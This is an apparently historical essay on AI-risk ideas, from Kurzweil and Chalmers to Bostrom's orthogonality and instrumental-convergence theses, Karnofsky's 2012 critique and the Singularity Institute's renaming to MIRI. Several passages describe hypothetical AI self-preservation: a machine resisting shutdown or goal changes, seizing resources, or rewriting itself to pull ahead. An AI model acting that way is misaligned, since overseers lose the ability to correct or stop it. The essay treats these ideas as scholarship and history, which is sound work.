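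In one calculation, he estimated how quickly nanobots, robots on the scale of molecules, could destroy all life on Earth by copying themselves using the carbon in living things. He put the carbon in all life at 10⁴⁵ atoms and the carbon in one nanobot at a million. Replacing everything alive would therefore take 10³⁹ nanobots, or about 130 doublings. At a hundred seconds per doubling, this takes three and a half hours. Because nanobots travel slowly, he thought the destruction would take weeks to spread around the globe. But an attacker could first spread them thinly and then set them off together, and the last fifty doublings would take about ninety minutes.

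Kurzweil expected each new technology to defend against the one before. Nanobots would end the threat of engineered viruses in the 2020s, and strong AI would later end the threat of malicious nanobots. He acknowledged that strong AI would then be an even greater existential risk, but his sequence included no later technology to defend against it.

He made concrete proposals for dealing with viruses and nanobots. He had asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars a year for defences against engineered diseases, and he wanted random blood tests to detect new pathogens early, faster approval of medical treatments and stronger international health organisations. He accepted short, targeted moratoriums. He also accepted a ban on nanobots that can replicate in nature, except for probes sent to other solar systems and a planetary "immune system" of defensive nanobots.

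Kurzweil had much less to offer on AI. He believed that a greater intelligence will always get around measures designed by a lesser one, so no purely technical safeguard could work. He cited Yudkowsky's work on friendly AI as useful for discussion, but thought nobody could yet guarantee that a future AI would have human values. His strategy, which he admitted was vague, was to promote liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society, and to let AI develop step by step in an open market, where each step has to win acceptance. He expected that AI would then become part of people's bodies and brains, and would reflect their values "because it will be us".

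The proposal also conflicts with Kurzweil's statement earlier in the same chapter that people cannot rely on trial and error when the risk is existential. A market works by trial and error. Customers reject a bad product after it has failed, which is too late if the product is a self-improving machine that nobody can recall. When the book appeared, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, called it a good book but complained that it describes the threats from genetic engineering and nanotechnology in detail, along with possible defences, and does not do the same for AI.

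*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps Kurzweil's earlier method, dates and optimism. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* described him as even more confident than before. Kurzweil also clarifies that he uses "singularity" as a metaphor for a change too radical for people to comprehend with their present intelligence, and that he does not predict an infinite rate of change.

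### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 Yudkowsky was tired of people treating all talk of a singularity as one theory. His *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), first published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, distinguished three theories and gave each a modest "core" claim and an ambitious "strong" claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
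| Accelerating Change | People expect as much change as they have seen in their own lives, but technological change feeds on itself and speeds up. | Technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date new inventions with fair precision. | Kurzweil, John Smart and perhaps Alvin Toffler |
| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind. | Predicting a superhuman mind requires a mind at least as intelligent, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. | Vinge |
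| Intelligence Explosion | Technology comes from intelligence, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, until minds far beyond the human reach physical limits. | Good and Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another. If intelligence produces technology and technology can improve intelligence, that is a reason to expect both that change will speed up and that a future with superhuman minds will be very strange.

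The strong claims contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. The strong Event Horizon view implies that the forecaster cannot do this, because it requires guessing what superhuman minds will invent. The strong Intelligence Explosion view implies that the forecast will be much too low, because the researchers improving the chips will by then think at the speed of transistors. These two views also conflict with each other, because the second predicts that intelligence will rise rapidly to the physical limits during a period that the first considers absolutely unpredictable.

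Yudkowsky mocked a fourth meaning of "singularity", which he blamed on people who had read a blog post about a newspaper article on the subject. They believed only that some "crazy nerds" expect something huge to happen, and called it a religion for geeks. He wanted critics to pick a thesis with premises and a conclusion and attack that. The request was reasonable, but it also suited him, because his school depends least on forecasts that anyone could check in the next few years.

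LessWrong, the discussion site he founded, still uses his classification of three schools in its wiki entry on the singularity, where it says it is mainly interested in the intelligence explosion.

### Growth without a smooth curve

A small calculation shows how Kurzweil's curve differs from an intelligence explosion. It is only an illustration and does not model any real system. Let *I* be the capability of a machine that improves itself, starting at 1, and let it grow at the rate

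d*I*/d*t* = *I*ᵖ.

The exponent *p* describes how much an increase in capability helps the machine find the next one. If *p* = 1, growth is proportional to capability and *I* follows an exponential curve, e^*t*. If *p* = 0.5, a more capable machine still improves faster, but by a shrinking percentage, and *I* = (1 + *t*/2)². If *p* = 1.5, the percentage rises as the machine improves, and *I* = 1/(1 − *t*/2)².

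| *p* | *I* at *t* = 0.5 | *I* at *t* = 1 | *I* at *t* = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | about 3.8 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | about 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4 | 400 |

With *p* = 1.5, *I* goes to infinity at *t* = 2. No real machine could do that, so the equation would stop applying as the machine neared some physical limit. An exponential curve never reaches infinity at any finite time, as Kurzweil notes in his 2024 book. The fastest growth in the table is therefore not exponential, and someone can expect it without accepting any of Kurzweil's curves.

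Early in the process, the three cases look much alike. A forecaster who observes the machine with *p* = 1.5 up to *t* = 0.5 and assumes exponential growth will predict a capability of about 9 at *t* = 1.9, when the true value is 400. If *p* is 0.5, the same method predicts too high a capability. A trend that fits the past well can therefore still give a date that is too early or too late.

The equation has no term for what the machine does with its capability. The growth curve is the same whether the machine cures diseases or spreads them, so the outcome could be good or bad at any value of *p*.

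*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) makes a similar point about the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile led to an average of *k* new neutrons, and the reaction died out if *k* was below 1. Fermi let *k* reach 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons appeared after a delay. With the same *k* from the immediate neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Someone who had only watched the neutron count, without understanding the physics, could not have known how close the pile was to going out of control.

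Yudkowsky did not claim that intelligence behaves like uranium. He used the pile to ask how much further improvement an AI gets from each improvement it makes, and sketched three answers:

- **The returns may shrink.** If the work an AI invests in itself pays off only as the logarithm of that work, reinvesting achieves almost nothing. With 1,000 units of work and natural logarithms, the payoff is 6.908, and after any number of further rounds it is still below 6.915. Life goes on much as before.
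- **The returns may be just large enough to sustain growth.** AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, and people have some chance to react.
- **The returns may be large and quick.** A single AI rewrites its own software, acquires more computers and pulls far ahead.

He favoured the last answer, but admitted that nobody understood the possible designs for minds well enough to calculate the returns as Fermi had calculated *k*. He also distinguished an intelligence explosion from rapid economic growth in general. In Robin Hanson's model, an economy run by software copies of human brains doubles in size within months, although nobody in it is more intelligent than a human. In a footnote, Yudkowsky wrote that whether an AI's rise to great power is good or bad depends "strictly on the AI's goal system".

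### Chalmers restates the argument

The philosopher David Chalmers, known for his work on consciousness, tried to find out how much the argument for superintelligence really needs to assume. He began after an invitation to speak at the Singularity Institute's 2009 conference. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, kept the word "singularity" but used it for Good's intelligence explosion, and gave the argument three premises:

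1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, before long.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
3. If that happens, superintelligence will follow soon after.

Chalmers defined superintelligence as intelligence at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate decision to prevent the research. So Chalmers did not claim that superintelligence is inevitable.

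For the first premise, he argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He also argued that the brain is a machine that engineers will eventually be able to simulate closely. For the second, he supposed that engineers will create AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve. Writing programs and training learning systems are probably extendible, but human reproduction is not, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent babies.

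The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Both sequences begin with the same 10 per cent gain, so that first gain would not show which sequence was under way.

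Chalmers disagreed with Kurzweil about when human-level AI would arrive and how to estimate the date. He thought the history of AI showed that software was the main obstacle, so hardware trends were a poor guide. He would have been surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He wrote before the rapid advances in machine learning of the 2010s, and his thirty-year estimate may prove too cautious. That would not weaken his argument, because he had allowed a timescale of centuries to avoid relying on any such estimate.

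For readers who doubt that "intelligence" is one measurable thing, he also replaced it with any ability that helps a machine create machines with more of that ability, such as programming. An explosion in programming ability would matter only if it raised other abilities that people care about. He found it more plausible that it would raise the ability to do science than the ability to be happy, and he suspected that intelligence might correlate less well with wisdom than with calculation.

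The rest of *The Singularity* is about how to get a good outcome, and includes an analysis of constraints that people might place on the design of AI. The LessWrong entry summarises Chalmers's advice as building the right values into the first AIs. The same journal published twenty-six responses by philosophers, scientists and others. Chalmers (2012) replied to them in *The singularity* and held to his main conclusion that there will be superintelligent systems within centuries unless something defeats the process.

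### Separating intelligence from goals

Arguing that superintelligence is coming does not show that it is dangerous. Kurzweil thought it would share human values because it would be partly human. Vinge's school held that people could predict nothing about a superintelligence, which meant they could not predict that it would do harm. To argue for the risk, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had to show that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and that people can predict some things about a machine without knowing its goals.

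Yudkowsky had reached the first of these conclusions by about 2003, while rethinking his own plans. He presented it to more readers in 2008, in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic volume that Bostrom co-edited. He described old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently thought the woman was attractive in herself, and didn't ask why a giant insect would be attracted to her. People make the same mistake about AI when they assume that any sufficiently intelligent mind would find kindness appealing.

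Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, quotes this passage and names the orthogonality thesis. He holds that "more or less" any degree of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine could be superbly intelligent in this sense and have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on the beaches of Boracay.

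The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A mind that urgently wants to be stupid and can change itself will probably not stay intelligent for long.

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally right and then want to do it, as the young Yudkowsky had believed. But if, as the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought, beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, learning what is right would not be enough. Bostrom welcomes Hume's support but does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be very intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might also be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

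Bostrom treats rationality in a similar way. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because the man could still be excellent at planning, and a machine's power comes from its skill at planning. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a later paper on the thesis, goes further and suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence".

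These replies defend the thesis by narrowing it to a claim about which minds are possible, not how likely engineers are to build a dangerous one. Bostrom adds that the thesis does not imply it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, even for people who knew how to build one. He also thinks a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to program than humanlike values. That is a reason to worry about engineers specifying goals directly, but it does not show what goals a machine would acquire in some other way.

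His second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, because those aims help with almost any final goal. An agent is usually more likely to achieve a future goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to protect itself even if it places no value on its own life. It also has a reason to stop others from changing its goals, because a future version with different goals would no longer work towards the present ones. Better technology and more resources are also useful for most goals.

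The idea came from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in two 2008 papers that all advanced AI systems are likely to have certain "basic drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom called the papers pioneering but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge that a machine might struggle to resist. Most people, for example, file a tax return because not filing would cause trouble for nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

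Together, the theses supply the explanation that the basic argument for AI risk lacked. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) found a third thesis implicit in Bostrom's discussion. It attributed the danger to the "good tricks" of means-end reasoning that an AI would stumble upon, some of which are not benign. For example, a machine that counts sand could resist being switched off and take resources that people need, because both would help it count.

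This is weaker than a proof. Other reasons can outweigh an agent's reason to survive, and an agent whose goal concerns only the next minute has little reason to care about next year. Bostrom himself lists cases in which an agent would change its own goals, for example to make a credible promise to a partner who can inspect them, or because storing part of its goal takes more resources than that part is ever likely to be worth. Taking resources is a good plan only if the machine is powerful enough to succeed or expects that nobody will stop it.

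Bostrom also answers Kurzweil's hope that AI will have human values because it will be us. He agrees that a superintelligence copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives. But the copying or later enhancements could corrupt those motives, and an AI built another way would have no human original to inherit them from.

### What Muehlhauser and Salamon would not defend

By 2012 people at the Singularity Institute were stating openly which of Kurzweil's claims they could do without. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked there, wrote *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) as a short survey for newcomers. They noted that readers associate the word "singularity" with several claims they did not intend to defend, and began by listing what they would not assume:

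- that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, will continue
- that progress in hardware determines progress in software, or that faster computers necessarily mean faster thought
- that technological trends are exponential and not S-shaped, or even that progress in AI will speed up
- that human-level AI can run on a conventional computer
- that intelligent machines will be conscious or have thoughts that are about things in the way human thoughts are
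- that early AIs will exist in one place or be easy to separate from a body

They also refused to tell detailed stories about the future, because every added step makes a story less probable. A story with ten steps, each 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, has about a 35 per cent chance of coming true.

The items about hardware and exponential trends drop most of what Kurzweil used to calculate his date. Those about computers and consciousness respond to philosophers who deny that a computer can have a mind. Chalmers had answered these philosophers similarly, by judging intelligence only by what a system does.

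Muehlhauser and Salamon then argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow through an intelligence explosion. They also argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. They no longer relied on Kurzweil's curves, but they still shared his hope for what superintelligence could do.

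## 2006 to 2013: the Singularity Institute gives up its summit and its name

Muehlhauser and Salamon were working for the Singularity Institute when they listed the claims about the singularity that they would not defend. The institute ran an annual conference on the subject, which Kurzweil had helped to found. By the end of 2012, the institute had sold the conference and agreed to give up its own name.

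### The Singularity Summits

The Singularity Institute moved from Georgia to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and that July it again sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's conference, this time in Caracas. Its own conference, the Singularity Summit, began as a free one-day event at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. A month before the event, Yudkowsky (2006) posted the press release, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, to an Extropian mailing list. The release defined the singularity as "a hypothesized creation of superintelligence as technology accelerates over the coming decades". This definition conflates the intelligence explosion with accelerating change, which Yudkowsky would separate a year later in his three schools.

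Kurzweil was the keynote speaker. The programme also included Max More, Bostrom, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, and Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory. Peter Thiel, a founder of PayPal, moderated with Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director. Thiel had joined the institute's board of advisers in February and had just finished matching up to $100,000 in donations to it. His hedge fund, Kurzweil's website and the Stanford Transhumanist Association co-sponsored the Summit.

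Emerson wanted people to see the Summit as Stanford's. When the blog Fight Aging! called the institute the main force behind it, he replied that this was only partly accurate, because a Stanford academic programme had organised the event and the institute was one of several co-sponsors (Fight Aging!, *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*). The *San Francisco Chronicle* nevertheless described the Summit as a "coming-out party" for transhumanism.

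The Singularity Summit covered the dangers of AI from the start. Bostrom asked whether superintelligence would reduce existential risks, Kurzweil asked, among other things, how people would stay in control, and Yudkowsky asked how to shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit. But the summit also covered much else. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists brain-computer interfaces, robotics and regenerative medicine among the topics of later years, when about 25 speakers appeared over two days.

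The Summit's audience grew. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, counted about 600 people at the second Summit, and the institute later gave a figure of about 1,000. The press still treated the Summit as a transhumanist gathering. Forbes (2009) ran its pictures of that year's Summit under the heading "The Transhumanists Arrive" and reported that one crowd favourite was a talk on the future of the car industry that included videos of robotic cars. Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, told the magazine that people living after the singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish". At the same Summit, a reporter for The New Atlantis watched Vassar moderate a panel "on no particular topic" with Yudkowsky, Thiel and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for a cure for ageing.

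Mic's *Human Immortality*, a report on the 2012 Summit, opens with quotations from speakers. One speaker's description of friendly AI as "the key to saving the world" appears just after lines about escaping death and re-engineering the human genome. Readers who knew the institute only from such coverage had little reason to think that its argument about AI was separate from these other ideas.

Kurzweil's formal connection with the institute was weaker than it appeared. *The Singularity Wars*, a 2013 post by a supporter who had come across the institute in 2005, originally listed him as a member of the institute's board for several years up to 2010. A commenter who had read the board's minutes replied that Kurzweil and Emerson seemed to have misunderstood each other, and that Kurzweil "didn't know he was on the Board" for most of that time. This account is second-hand, since the commenter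 was not there in those years, but it is consistent with another comment that Kurzweil had attended at most one board meeting.

### Singularity University

Kurzweil put more effort into Singularity University, which he co-founded in 2008 and which launched publicly in February 2009. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems* (2009) named Pete Worden, the director of NASA's Ames Research Center, as another of the people behind it, and Google as a sponsor. Students from ten disciplines would spend nine weeks at a NASA site learning about one another's fields and looking for ways to overcome poverty, hunger and pandemics.

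The Bay Area now had a Singularity Institute and a Singularity University, both with links to Kurzweil. *The Singularity Wars*, written by a supporter, said they had "almost nothing to do with each other except for the word". The university mostly taught people about the next generation of technology, which Yudkowsky called "technoyay". One commenter was sure the university would dispute this. On Kurzweil's definition, helping people contribute to accelerating change is work on the singularity. The supporter accepted that the word could now be used that way, which was a good reason for the Singularity Institute to stop using it, since the institute meant something else by it.

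### AI researchers consider the singularity

By this time, AI researchers had begun to respond to the idea. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its 25 members included Thrun, who had been on the programme of the first Summit. Many of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, which the chairs chose partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA.

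Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. They took Kurzweil as the best example of the utopian view and traced the fear of catastrophe to popular novels and films. They did not mention the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky or Bostrom. The panel knew of more serious sources, since AAAI's description of its task cites Good and Vinge. But the interim report groups forecasts of utopia and disaster together as "radical" views that frighten the public.

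The panel suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable, but the interim report gives almost none of that explanation. The closest it comes is the chairs' remark that AI researchers found progress in their field somewhat disappointing, which is a reason to expect advanced AI later but has no bearing on whether people could control it. The panel also wanted more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems might behave, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". So the panel thought part of the institute's subject worth studying, even though it doubted the scenario behind it.

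In a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed "too alarmist". Five years after the panel, he saw a change of attitude in a good fraction of AI researchers. He attributed this mainly to machine perception finally starting to work. If he was right, researchers became more willing to consider the risk argument largely because AI improved, and an institute with a more sober name might have met much the same scepticism in 2009.

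### Karnofsky's critique

The institute's most thorough critic at the time was a potential funder. Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, and people had repeatedly asked him to assess the institute. In May 2012, he explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend it (Karnofsky, 2012). He thought that reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising area for philanthropy, but he criticised the institute itself and made three objections to its plan.

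Karnofsky argued first that a superintelligence designed to be friendly would still be extraordinarily dangerous. Even if the institute had a proof that its design was safe, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it, he put the chance that switching the machine on would lead to disaster above 90 per cent. The proof could contain a mistake, the definition of safety could be wrong, or the machine could have a false picture of the world. He also argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and this plan allowed for no trial run. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90 per cent figure.

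His second objection was that the institute had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays the result and leaves the decision to its user. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, but it does not drive the car. Karnofsky thought nearly all software worked as a tool or could be made to, and that an advanced tool would be much safer than an agent. He thought it could even help researchers work out how to build a safe agent.

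A systems administrator replied in the comments on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. When one of his programs answers a question reliably, he wrote, he lets it act on the answer with as little human input as possible, because that saves him work. Karnofsky had considered people who build agents in a race for power, and thought security measures were needed to stop them because they would ignore any theory of friendliness. The administrator's motive was only convenience, a motive careful people can have too. So even if tools are safer, their users have a standing reason to turn them into agents.

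The third objection was that the institute's scenario required many specific things to be true. Less general AI might first change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. Or programmers might find that making a system intelligent and making it helpful were in practice the same job. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly AI would prove irrelevant or unimportant.

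Karnofsky then turned to the organisation. It spent much of its time on blogging and rationality training, and in 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, about 22 per cent of that year's budget. It also lacked impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but from watching them at the Summits he suspected both disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want innovation in general to go faster, and Kurzweil seemed to think safety came from transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky wondered whether they supported the institute because of the Summit or to encourage ambitious technology, rather than because they cared about friendly AI. He agreed with what he had heard them say.

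If he was right about the two men, the singularity community had given the institute money and famous names, but neither man accepted the institute's main argument.

Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011, reviewed a draft and largely agreed. He thought the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or mistaken but not yet clearly answered in the institute's writing. In the comments he described "comprehensive changes" already under way. When he first phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation.

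The critique therefore made the case for the reforms public but did not start them. In a longer reply later that year, Muehlhauser acknowledged that the institute's name was one reason people thought its case depended on a sudden leap in machine intelligence. He argued that the case required only that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people want, and that research could improve the odds.

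### The sale and the new name

On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit, while the institute "transitions to a more research-focused organization". According to 33rd Square's *Singularity University Keeps On Acquiring* (2012), the deal included the rights to the name "Singularity Institute". The university had taken over the website Singularity Hub days earlier, and the blog saw both purchases as an effort to unite the various Singularity brands. According to Wikipedia's *Singularity University*, the university was also becoming a for-profit company at the time.

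The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) told supporters that the institute would change its name as part of the agreement, "to reduce brand confusion", and would help to produce the Summit in some later years. Most of the money would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". In the same issue, Muehlhauser announced a "pivot to research". He argued that the institute now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers, if it could afford to hire them.

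The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. MIRI repeated that it had promised Singularity University a change of name, and attributed its choice to "market research". Researchers had said that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and that the name should be very general because an organisation's work can change. MIRI's models included the Stanford AI Laboratory, the Santa Fe Institute and the Institute for Advanced Study. It did not say how many researchers it had asked or how it had picked them.

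MIRI added that its mission "remains the same", namely to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. On its tax forms from 2010 to 2012, the first purpose listed was to develop the theory of "safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2013 this changed to making sure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, through research, public awareness and advice. The 2013 wording still allowed MIRI to build such an intelligence itself "as necessary", whereas MIRI now calls for AI development to stop. The claim of continuity was fair on the central point, because the institute had turned away from its original aim of hastening superintelligence about ten years before it changed its name.

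### A trademark settlement or a bid for academic standing

LessWrong readers immediately disagreed about the reason for the name change. One thought it looked like an attempt to escape the old name's bad image. Another thought the agreement with Singularity University was enough to explain it.

The sale explains the timing of the name change. A buyer that was collecting Singularity brands had paid for the institute's, and the institute had committed to finding a new name. The institute had been investing in the word until shortly before, which suggests that it had not long planned to drop it. It had acquired the web address singularity.org, which by July 2011 led to its page of questions and answers about the singularity, and it was still operating from that address when it announced the new name.

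But the agreement only required a name that people would not confuse with the university's. "The Friendly AI Institute" would have met that condition and described the work better. The institute chose a less descriptive name because researchers said they preferred that kind, and it took its examples of such names from universities and independent research centres. It had held its first week-long workshop on logic and probability in November, before the sale, and had spun off its rationality training that year. These choices support the view that it wanted to recruit researchers and look like a place where they would work.

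The two readings are compatible, because the settlement explains why the institute lost its old name and the wish for academic standing explains why it chose the new one. That wish may also have made the institute more willing to sell, but its announcements contain no direct evidence of this. They also contain no sign that it was rejecting transhumanism, which MIRI's notice does not mention. Two days after the change of name, MIRI published Muehlhauser's book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, so it kept Good's term while giving up Vinge's. An introductory paper by Yudkowsky and colleagues now has MIRI's name at the top, but the statement of purpose in its abstract still begins "The Singularity Institute aims".

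The institute also continued to use the Summit to impress academics. When its staff visited IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, on 14 December, apparently eight days after the sale, the notice to IDSIA's researchers advertised the conference, its thousand attendees and its coverage in *Time* and *Wired*.

Supporters were mostly pleased with the separation. *The Singularity Wars* describes the Summit as the institute's main publicity device, where "geek heroes" lent the institute credibility by agreeing to appear on stage, but also as "always off-topic". One commenter was delighted to see it go, found it bizarre that the institute had been "giving people who didn't really agree with us stage time", and now expected to donate more. Another thought MIRI's closest relatives, apart from others working on existential risk, were charity evaluators such as GiveWell. GiveWell had declined to recommend the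 institute less than a year earlier.

The supporter who wrote the post also congratulated MIRI on dropping two taboo words, "singularity" and "artificial intelligence". The second had embarrassed software companies since the early 1990s, when funding and enthusiasm for AI collapsed. MIRI probably did not drop the term for that reason, since two of the laboratories it cited as models have "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their names.

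### Centres at Oxford and Cambridge

The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 with Bostrom as director, seven years before MIRI adopted its own neutral name. It could publish in academic journals and speak to officials with the university's authority. Bostrom saw an advantage in having one organisation inside a university and another outside, because the first could more easily interest academics and policymakers, while the second could hire people with unusual backgrounds.

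The Oxford institute's name included neither "singularity" nor "transhumanism", but its staff engaged with both. The speaker list for the 2006 Summit, which the blogger nemorathwald (2006) reproduced in *The Singularity Summit*, gives Bostrom's Oxford title. In 2013, *The Singularity Wars* still described the institute's work as "various transhumanist topics", with a strong programme on existential risk and machine intelligence.

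The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge followed in mid-2012. It attracted a lot of press before it had any money, and in early 2013 it was waiting to hear about a large grant it had applied for jointly with the Oxford institute. Unlike the Singularity Institute, it had no singularity brand or conference. The phrase "existential risk" in its name did have a transhumanist history, since Bostrom had used it in his 2002 paper in a transhumanist journal.

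## 2012 to 2016: AI risk is rewritten for academic readers

In January 2012, Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute began a published exchange with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel by listing what they agreed on. The list, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), starts with two transhumanist beliefs: that the right technology can prevent involuntary death, and that merging with technology can enhance people. Risks to humanity come later. A reader who rejected both transhumanist beliefs could still have accepted the argument for AI risk, but might not have read that far. Over the next four years, Bostrom and others rewrote the argument for such readers.

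### The Oxford conference

On 10 December 2012, four days after Singularity University announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit, the Future of Humanity Institute opened a conference at Oxford on the impacts and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller organised the academic side. They held it jointly with the annual meeting of researchers who were trying to build AGI, and most of those researchers attended both.

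In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, his editorial for the journal issue that followed, Müller (2014) reports that the organisers accepted 11 of the 39 submitted papers after double-blind review. Nine contributions appeared in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. The organisers had called for papers on impacts of every kind, but the authors wrote mostly about risks, so Müller dropped "impacts" from the title.

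Müller's editorial is only about general AI. The researchers who founded AI in the 1950s wanted to build an agent with general intelligence, but nearly all AI research in Müller's day was on specialised technology. He describes the danger that people could lose control of their future to general AI. He does not discuss ordinary machine safety, such as whether a factory robot stops when somebody walks in front of it.

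If the stakes include human extinction, he argued, even a 3 per cent chance is enough to justify research, just as a 3 per cent chance of a crash would be enough to make a passenger get off a plane. His argument did not require readers to believe that the AGI researchers were on the right path. The plane comparison works for research because research requires little sacrifice, as getting off a plane usually does. It would not by itself justify a measure that requires a large sacrifice, such as stopping AI development, because then the size of the probability matters a great deal.

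No contributor to the issue used "singularity" to describe the future of AI, and only one submission had the word in its title or subtitle. Müller concluded that the word was "pretty much discredited in academic circles", with the notable exception of Chalmers's article and the debate about it. He associated it with transhumanism, "ideological techno-optimism" and predictions like Kurzweil's, which he said ignored the difficulties and risks of AI, for example by equating intelligence with computing power. He also noted that the Singularity Institute had changed its name.

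His count is weak evidence about academics in general, because the call for papers used the terms "AGI" and "superintelligent machines", and authors tend to use the organisers' vocabulary to get a paper accepted. But the word "singularity" had never had much academic standing. Chalmers had observed that the singularity was discussed mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's workshops, and he suspected that its speculative flavour had put academics off.

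The issue's content changed less than its vocabulary. Müller himself wrote that there seemed to be reasons to think AI and related technologies were accelerating. Anders Sandberg, once a regular on the Extropians' mailing list, asked whether a computer emulation of a laboratory animal's brain could suffer and have rights. But peer review also allowed disagreement. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh tested five famous sets of predictions about AI, including Kurzweil's, and found them poor, especially the optimistic ones. András Kornai argued that a sufficiently rational and autonomous agent would necessarily come to understand what is moral, a view close to one Yudkowsky had held as a teenager.

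Müller ended with doubts about the whole field. He said that a superintelligence might have no goals, and that nobody knew enough about it to rule this out. He worried that the field's efforts could look "more like theological speculation than like science or analytic philosophy".

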